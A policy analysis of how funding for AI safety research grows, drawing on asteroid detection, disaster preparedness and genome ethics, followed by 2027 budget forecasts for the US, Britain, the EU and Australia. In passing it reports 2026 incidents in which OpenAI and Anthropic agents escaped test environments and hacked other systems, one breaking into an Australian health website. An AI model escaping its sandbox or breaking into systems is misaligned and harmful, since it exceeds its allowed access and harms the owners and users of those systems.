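| 2018 | $50 million | $76 million | Congress adds money for a mission to deflect an asteroid |
| 2019 | $150 million | $157 million | NASA requests money for that mission itself |

#### What the target did

The target alone did not bring in money. For about five years after the law, NASA spent less on the search than on travel for its headquarters staff. Dreier, of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, argues that the budget grew when the search became useful to someone else. Astronauts could not visit an asteroid until NASA had found a suitable one, and the budget requests for 2011 and 2014 both gave this as a reason. Later, a laboratory in Maryland needed a new planetary mission, and Congress began paying it to develop DART, the deflection mission, two years before NASA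 asked for the money.

The NASA Office of Inspector General instead describes the programme's rapid growth as a response to the 2005 law. The law cannot explain why the growth began in 2010, but it probably helped. It led to a National Research Council report, published early that year, on what NASA could achieve with different budgets. When the White House changed its plans for astronauts, NASA had a legal duty to cite and a set of costed options.

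The target became more useful once NASA would clearly miss it. In 2020 the auditors told NASA to ask for the money to meet it, and in 2022 NASA committed to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed for the search. Congress ordered yearly reports until NASA reaches 90%. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) puts the share found by April 2025 at about 45%, up from 24% in 2014. The auditors cited the target as a model because it gave a quantity and a date, unlike NASA's promise to "increase" its contribution to international cooperation.

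Even so, a shortage of money delayed the telescope from 2026 to 2028 and raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. NASA plans to spend much less on planetary defence after 2027. In May 2025 the office in charge had one full-time civil servant, although six in ten Americans thought watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

The share of asteroids found is also less certain than it looks, because NASA has to estimate how many there are in total. In 2014 the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA OIG Report* put the share at about 10%, less than half the figure the same auditors now give for that year.

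#### What Chelyabinsk did

On 15 February 2013, an 18-metre object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs. The blast blew out windows and injured more than 1,000 people. It was a classic focusing event, and NASA's budget for finding asteroids doubled the following fiscal year.

Dreier points out that the White House had settled on that increase before the explosion. The first request prepared afterwards was slightly lower. Chelyabinsk may have helped protect the increase in Congress, which had provided little more than a third of the sum requested for 2011. But at a House hearing that March, Bolden was still telling members why NASA would miss their target. "The bottom line is the funding did not come," he said, according to the Spaceguard Centre's *Asteroid Threat Collides with Earthly Budget Realities in Congress*.

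The explosion was also a poor argument for the search that Congress had ordered. At 18 metres, the object was far too small to count towards the target, so NASA could have found every asteroid the target covered and still given Chelyabinsk no warning. Campaigners who cite the AI incidents of 2026 face a similar problem if they want money for long-term alignment research, because better security might have prevented those break-ins.

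AI safety budgets have grown in a similar way to those for asteroid detection. AISI got more money as part of national security, just as the asteroid search got more as part of human spaceflight. But unlike with asteroids, nobody can list AI's dangers and check off 90% of them, and each new model may add more. A government could promise independent tests of every leading model before release, which would give auditors something to count, but a model can pass a test and still be dangerous.

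### Why preparing for disasters wins few votes

Politicians have a reason to neglect preparation if voters do not reward it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every American county. They looked at changes within each county and allowed for national swings.

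Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Only payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, had this effect, while clearing debris for a whole town did not. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

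Healy and Malhotra estimated the return on preparedness in two steps:

1. Spending 1% more over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, went with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent.
2. Flood defences last longer than one cycle. With 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, the benefit shrinks by a factor of about 1.48 every four years. The total value of a dollar is then 7.37 ÷ (1.48 − 1), or about $15.

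The $15 figure is very uncertain. The reported standard error gives a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first step alone, though even the low end is more than a dollar. The figure is also an average over past projects, so if the government chose the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would save less.

#### Do voters really not care?

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that voters were "interested only in the cure". Its two large national surveys found that most Americans wanted to spend more on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. Respondents also rewarded imaginary candidates more for prevention than for relief. Real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

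Both findings can be true. Healy and Malhotra studied votes rather than opinions, and voters cannot reward spending they have never heard of. Television crews film the relief effort after a flood, but not the levee work done five years earlier. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment in which the median American, asked to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, gave 48% to preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a summary of that experiment, attributes opposition to preparedness to missing or mistaken information about its advantages rather than a lack of personal experience of disasters. Legislators may be misinformed too, since the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that they typically think voters care more about relief.

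A major disaster can change this for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Engineers had been warning about the state's levees before the storm. In New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities in late 2006, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters called flood protection the top concern. The two questions differed, which explains some of the fall but hardly all of it.

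AI safety research has the same problem, since prevented accidents get little publicity. A minister who funds it may therefore need campaigners to publicise the decision. Campaigners cannot apply the $15 figure to AI, however. Healy and Malhotra had two decades of damage records from some 3,000 counties, while AI has no comparable history of disasters from which to calculate a return.

### Genome ethics and the 5% share

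The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, set aside money to study its own consequences. This did not take a mass campaign. In 1988 NIH chose James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, to lead its part of the project, and he said at the press conference on his appointment that some of the money should go to ethics. NIH first set aside about 3% of its genome budget for this work and later raised the share to 5%. The Department of Energy, its partner in the project, set aside about 3%.

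Watson explained the promise in an essay, *Genes and Politics* (1997). He ran Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which had once housed the Eugenics Record Office, and he feared that critics would call him a secret eugenicist if he did not act quickly. The promise probably also reassured members of Congress who worried about genetic discrimination and had to approve the project's budget. In 1993 Congress made it law, requiring NIH to spend at least 5% of its genome money on ethical and legal issues unless its genome director certified that too few proposals were good enough.

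The money paid for research on genetic privacy, the fair use of genetic tests and discrimination by insurers. Some critics joked that the programme existed to create jobs for bioethicists. In 1992, a House committee found that it had no proper way of turning research into policy. Its researchers also depended on grants from the project whose effects they were studying. Congress did not ban genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers until 2008, five years after the project ended, and the ban did not cover life insurance. The research probably helped supporters of the ban make their case, but so did years of lobbying by patients' groups.

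A fixed share appeals to campaigners because it grows with the budget and they don't have to win it again each year. It is easiest to get at the start of a big programme, before anyone else is counting on the money. A 5% share of the US government's spending on AI research outside the Pentagon would be about $167 million a year. That is more than all governments with known budgets now spend on AI safety, but far less than the one-third that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for.

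Watson's successors could apply the 5% rule to much of the world's genome mapping because governments and charities paid for most of it until a private rival appeared in 1998. But companies build the most advanced AI with their own money, so a similar rule for public research would not apply to their spending.

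## When to ask for money, and whether spending will rise in 2027

James Watson could promise money for genome ethics before anyone else had a claim to the budget. Campaigners for AI safety research seldom get such a clear opportunity, so they have to choose when to ask. Money they win now may go to the wrong problem, but if they wait until they know more, they will have less time. Two Oxford researchers studied this choice about a decade ago, when it mainly concerned donors and scientists.

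### Early work and late work

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) starts with the main reason to wait, which Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see clearly. A researcher who starts early may spend ten years on the wrong risk, or on a problem that industry would have solved anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

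Other work is more valuable when done early. Correcting a field's direction early wastes less work, and training stays useful for a whole career. Recruits bring in more recruits, so Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the following decade mainly on growing the field and setting its direction, and leave most research on specific risks until afterwards. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

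Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that nobody knows when the danger will arrive. One more researcher will make little difference if it comes late, because a large field will have worked on it for decades. But if it comes soon, few people will have worked on it, and only those already in the field can help. Ord accepted this as a major reason for doing some research early.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put the argument into a formula. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the resources spent on it adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra dollar therefore does half as much good if the total is twice as large. The value of work for an early arrival, divided by the value of work for a late one, is:

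(probability of early ÷ probability of late) × (aim of early work ÷ aim of late work) × (total resources if late ÷ total resources if early)

An "early" arrival meant one within 20 years, and a "late" arrival meant one 20 to 70 years away. Five to eight researchers at Cotton-Barratt's institute estimated each ratio, and multiplying the medians gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By this estimate, work for an early arrival did about three times as much good as work for a late one, although a late arrival was four to five times as likely.

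Cotton-Barratt's second model assumed that work attracts more work, so a field 1% larger today stays 1% larger. The comparison then depends on the size of each field so far, instead of the total spent by the deadline. The medians gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for a late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work for an early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and warned that swapping one colleague's estimates for another's could reverse the answer.

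More than half of those 20 years have now passed, and AI has advanced quickly. If an early arrival is now as likely as a late one and the other estimates stay the same, the ratio in favour of early work is 15 to 1 in the first model and 3 to 1 in the second. The other estimates have surely changed too, but the two models lead to different conclusions only if an early arrival is still fairly unlikely.

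#### An illustration with two dates

Suppose dangerous AI arrives in either 2030 or 2045, and each doubling of total safety spending lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. The table shows what an extra $100 million spent in 2027 would achieve. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Total spending by then | $10 billion | $60 billion |
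| Fall in the chance of disaster, if AI arrives then | 0.072 points | 0.012 points |
| The same, multiplied by the probability | 0.022 points | 0.008 points |

Nearly three quarters of the benefit comes from the early date, although the late date is more than twice as likely. Money that arrives in 2035 would be too late for the early date, so it would have to be about 3.6 times as well targeted as money spent in 2027 to do as much good.

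Someone who agrees with Ord that later research could be worth ten times as much should therefore still wait to ask for money, but anyone who thinks today's models are already similar enough to dangerous ones for tests on them to be useful should ask now.

Donors such as foundations can invest their money while they wait. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* allowed for this and still concluded that donors should probably spend more now. Campaigners have less reason to wait, because they have nothing to invest. Asking early also helps in the United States, where a stopgap funding bill usually continues existing programmes but does not start new ones.

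Asking early can also backfire. Cotton-Barratt worried that people who seemed confident of advanced AI arriving early would look silly if it didn't, and would then struggle to draw attention to later dangers. Campaigners can avoid this by asking for work that would be useful across several possible arrival dates. Ord similarly argues in *Broad Timelines* that there is too little evidence to pin down a date, and that people should plan their combined work around that uncertainty.

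### From a request to a result

Research money takes so long to arrive that a request made in 2027 may do nothing about a danger in 2028. The Alignment Project awarded its first grants almost seven months after its launch, for projects that last up to two years. The NSF programme was slower still, with a year of negotiation and longer grants.

A new American programme must first go through the budget process. The table is based on the assumption that Congress passes its spending law four months late, as it did for 2026, and that the agency then works as fast as the Alignment Project did.

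| Step | Through the president's budget | Through Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners make the request | Spring 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| The fiscal year begins | October 2028 | October 2027 |
| The spending law passes | Late January 2029 | Late January 2028 |
| The agency chooses projects | August 2029 | August 2028 |
| Results appear | 2030 to 2031 | 2029 to 2030 |

Campaigners worried about the next two or three years would do better to seek money for institutions that already have staff and access to models, such as AISI and CAISI. New university programmes and doctoral scholarships suit campaigners who expect the worst dangers in the 2030s. These programmes and scholarships also need to start earliest, because training a researcher takes years.

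### The American budget for 2027

Fiscal year 2027 began in October with none of its 12 regular spending bills enacted. A stopgap law that President Trump signed on 2 September funds agencies until 11 December. By 30 November the House had passed three of the bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

The Democrats won both chambers in November, which gives them a reason to delay the final spending bills. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that Patty Murray, who is set to chair the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants a stopgap into January so that the new majority can shape those bills. Rosa DeLauro, her counterpart in the House, would prefer to pass the uncontroversial bills in December and put off the rest until early 2027. The White House has suggested a stopgap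 that could last until 31 March.

CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap looked inevitable, but Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described a shutdown as increasingly possible. The parties disagree about paying for the war with Iran, and their spending totals are hundreds of billions of dollars apart.

Until Congress passes a regular bill, CAISI stays at $10 million a year unless it gets an exception. The White House's reported requests for exceptions are mostly for defence and space. The worst case for CAISI is a stopgap that lasts until the end of September. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* explains that this would block increases for the whole year, apart from any exceptions Congress wrote in.

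#### What each side has proposed

| | 2026 | President's request for 2027 | House committee's bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | $27 million | No sum in the bill's text |
| NIST research, without members' local projects | $844 million | $729 million | $725 million |
| NIST in total | $1,847 million | $854 million | $1,300 million |
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $4.0 billion | $7.0 billion |

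The president wanted to cut NIST's budget by more than half but raise CAISI's to $27 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for the July hearing with Michael Kratsios, reports that about $11 million of the increase would pay for tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The money would also support 34 new posts. When Kratsios told the hearing that CAISI could use more resources, he was supporting the administration's April request.

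The request gives CAISI's supporters an official figure to quote, which their April letter lacked. But the administration made the request before the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews, so it may no longer want everything it asked for.

The House committee's total for NIST is $446 million above the president's request, but none of the difference would go to NIST's main research budget. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) sets aside $275 million for research projects that members requested for their own districts, and $175 million to keep open a small-manufacturer advice network that the president wanted to close. House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculate in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* that the remaining research money is $4 million less than the president requested. So even if campaigners helped soften the cut to NIST,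 the committee protected local projects and manufacturers rather than AI testing.

The same committee was much more generous to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces controls on exports of advanced chips. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would nearly double the bureau's budget to $450 million, the amount the president requested. The Senate bill would give the bureau $414 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. So Congress can find money for technology policy when the president requests it and the purpose is to keep American technology from China. CAISI meets the first condition, because the president has requested money for it, and partly meets the second, because it evaluates Chinese models.

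The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on 12 November. The bill totals $81.1 billion, almost $4 billion more than the House's, which leaves more room for a small increase. But it funds both NIST and the census, and the committee notes that preparing the 2030 census will take "substantial additional resources".

Congress will probably not accept all of the president's proposed cuts to NSF, the agency most likely to fund safety research at universities. It mostly ignored the science cuts he wanted for 2026, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. Even the Republican House committee would give NSF $3 billion more than he wants for 2027. But the House bill would still cut NSF's budget by 20%, which would make a new AI safety programme harder to start.

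### The AI bills of the old Congress

The two House texts that would authorize more for CAISI don't provide any money. The June draft described by FedScoop would authorize $100 million a year, and H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million.

Passing H.R. 9363 unchanged could cause a problem, because its $20 million ceiling is $7 million less than the president requested for 2027. Supporters would gain a permanent legal basis for CAISI but might need a waiver or a change to the new law to get the larger sum. They could avoid this by replacing the figure with "such sums as may be necessary", a common phrase in authorizations.

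Jay Obernolte, the bill's author, hoped for a vote in December, but there is little time left. Bills that have not passed by 3 January expire with the old Congress, and after that Obernolte will be in the minority. Lori Trahan, who wrote the June draft with him, is already reworking another of their joint bills, the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would require companies to report more safety incidents, and to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help to build their successors. This would make companies do more safety work but would not itself pay for independent research.

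The Senate has its own bill to put CAISI into law, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which two Democrats and two Republicans introduced in February. It would require NIST to develop ways of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. A version left committee in 2024 but went no further. One of its sponsors, Maria Cantwell, will chair the Senate Commerce Committee in the new Congress, so a new version should at least get a hearing.

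### A Democratic Congress

According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House in January, against 173 for the Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. They will still need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

CAISI will have better-placed supporters than before. Cantwell signed the letter that won its first $10 million in 2024. DeLauro and Grace Meng, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that funds NIST, were among the recipients of the April letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation. If Meng becomes chair of the subcommittee, as its senior Democrat normally would, she will write the first draft of its next bill. Funding may still not rise, because DeLauro and Meng have many other programmes to rescue. House Democrats objected to the cuts to NIST,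 but also to cuts in legal aid, NASA's science programme and grants to prevent violence.

A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen House members from both parties. It plans to help write bills and to use its members' contacts to find out what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions. A caucus cannot provide money, but its members could each ask the subcommittee for the same sum for CAISI. The subcommittee would then have matching requests from colleagues, which outside groups cannot provide by writing a letter.

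Exit polls suggested that AI and data centres mattered to many voters, and campaign groups spent heavily on the issue. Transformer wrote after the election that groups in favour of AI safety had done well and the industry's groups had done badly. But it added that AI had decided few races outside some local contests, so not many of the new members owe their seats to the issue.

Incoming Democratic leaders have so far talked more about investigations than about research budgets. Lau and colleagues list chip exports, Nvidia and AI companies' safety incidents among the planned subjects. Hearings could help CAISI if witnesses show that the government lacks staff who can check what companies tell it. But they could also take up lawmakers' time and lead mainly to new rules for companies.

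### Reasons not to spend

The Trump administration also prefers to have companies do the work. On 29 September 2026 it launched the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

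An official looking for savings can cite the accord as proof that companies are already paying. That argument is reasonable for routine checks on a company's own products but weaker for research, because auditors need reliable shared tests, which companies tend to underfund. The auditors will also compete with public institutes for the same few experts. But if the administration gives CAISI the job of maintaining the standards, the accord could help justify a larger budget.

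Falling share prices have a less certain effect. Chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value in October and November. If the fall continues, donors whose wealth depends on AI will have less to give, which strengthens the case for public money. But it may also lower tax revenue and lead some ministers to think AI is becoming less urgent. Over a single year, any of these effects will probably be small compared with the sums the parties are already arguing about.

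### Britain, the EU and Australia

It is not yet clear when Britain's AISI will get its extra £120 million. DSIT could raise the yearly budget straight to £100 million in 2027/28, or it could provide £20 million of the extra money in the first year, £40 million in the second and £60 million in the third, which would make the 2027/28 budget £80 million. Gradual growth would suit a field short of experienced people, but the largest increase would come last, and a new minister or a change of policy could stop it.

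The next spending review is due in 2027, so campaigners who want AISI to spend more on outside research should approach DSIT early that year. They will probably be more persuasive if they can say what the extra £120 million will not cover.

Britain also holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In a statement from the prime minister's office on 30 November, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI, including independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Host governments like something to announce, and the 2023 Bletchley Park summit sped up the creation of an institute. But a compact that every G20 member accepts will probably contain principles rather than budgets. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which may be a more direct route to money.

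The European Union has less freedom to increase spending in 2027, because that is the last year of its current seven-year budget. A large new programme would have to be part of the next budget, which begins in January 2028 and needs the agreement of every member state. Until then, the European Commission can move money within existing programmes or sign further contracts like the €9 million one for testing general-purpose models. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, after their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Investigators will need technical help to judge whether the companies could have prevented this, so the Commission may need to find money for that help before the next budget begins.

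Australia normally presents its federal budget in May. The government has a strong reason to add to its AI Safety Institute's A$29.9 million, since OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian health website. But few Australians have heard of the institute, and the treasurer could respond to the break-in by giving the money to the cyber security agency instead.

### How likely is an increase?

These likelihoods are judgements made in early December 2026.

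| Jurisdiction | What would count as an increase | Likelihood | Event that would change it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress lets CAISI spend more than $10 million in fiscal year 2027 | 60% | A stopgap for the rest of the fiscal year, which would reduce it to about 15% |
| Britain | AISI's budget for 2027/28 is above £60 million | 95% | A decision by DSIT to hold back the new money for later years |
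| European Union | The Commission commits new money in 2027 to testing general-purpose models | 60% | Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would raise it to about 75% |
| Australia | The 2027 budget adds money for the AI Safety Institute | 60% | Another serious break-in by an AI agent, which would raise it to about 80% |

The American figure depends on two guesses. The first is a 75% chance that Congress passes a regular bill for NIST before the fiscal year ends, as it did for 2024 and 2026 but not for 2025. The second is a 75% chance that such a bill would raise CAISI's limit. The president's request, the Democrats' victory and the summer's incidents all make an increase more likely, but Congress has kept the limit at $10 million for three years running. Multiplying the two gives 56%. If Congress passes a full-year stopgap instead, CAISI might still get an exception, which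 adds about 4 points.

Spending has about a 40% chance of rising to at least $20 million, since both the president's request and H.R. 9363 reach that level. The chance of it reaching $100 million is below 5%, because no committee has approved anything close to that amount.

The British forecast is much safer because the Treasury has already announced the money. Even with gradual growth, AISI would gain about $26 million in 2027/28, more than CAISI would if Congress granted the president's whole request. Outside researchers are less certain to benefit, because AISI dropped its plan for a second round of the Alignment Project in 2026 and could spend the new money on its own testers. There is about an even chance that it opens another round of at least £10 million in 2027. That chance would rise sharply if DSIT gave research grants a separate line in AISI's budget.

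In the EU, the main uncertainty is whether the Commission will pay for new tests or rely on companies' evidence and its existing staff. In Australia, it is whether the treasurer sees the health website break-in as a failure of AI safety or of ordinary computer security. Campaigners there have until about March to argue that it was an AI safety failure, because most of the May budget will be settled by April.
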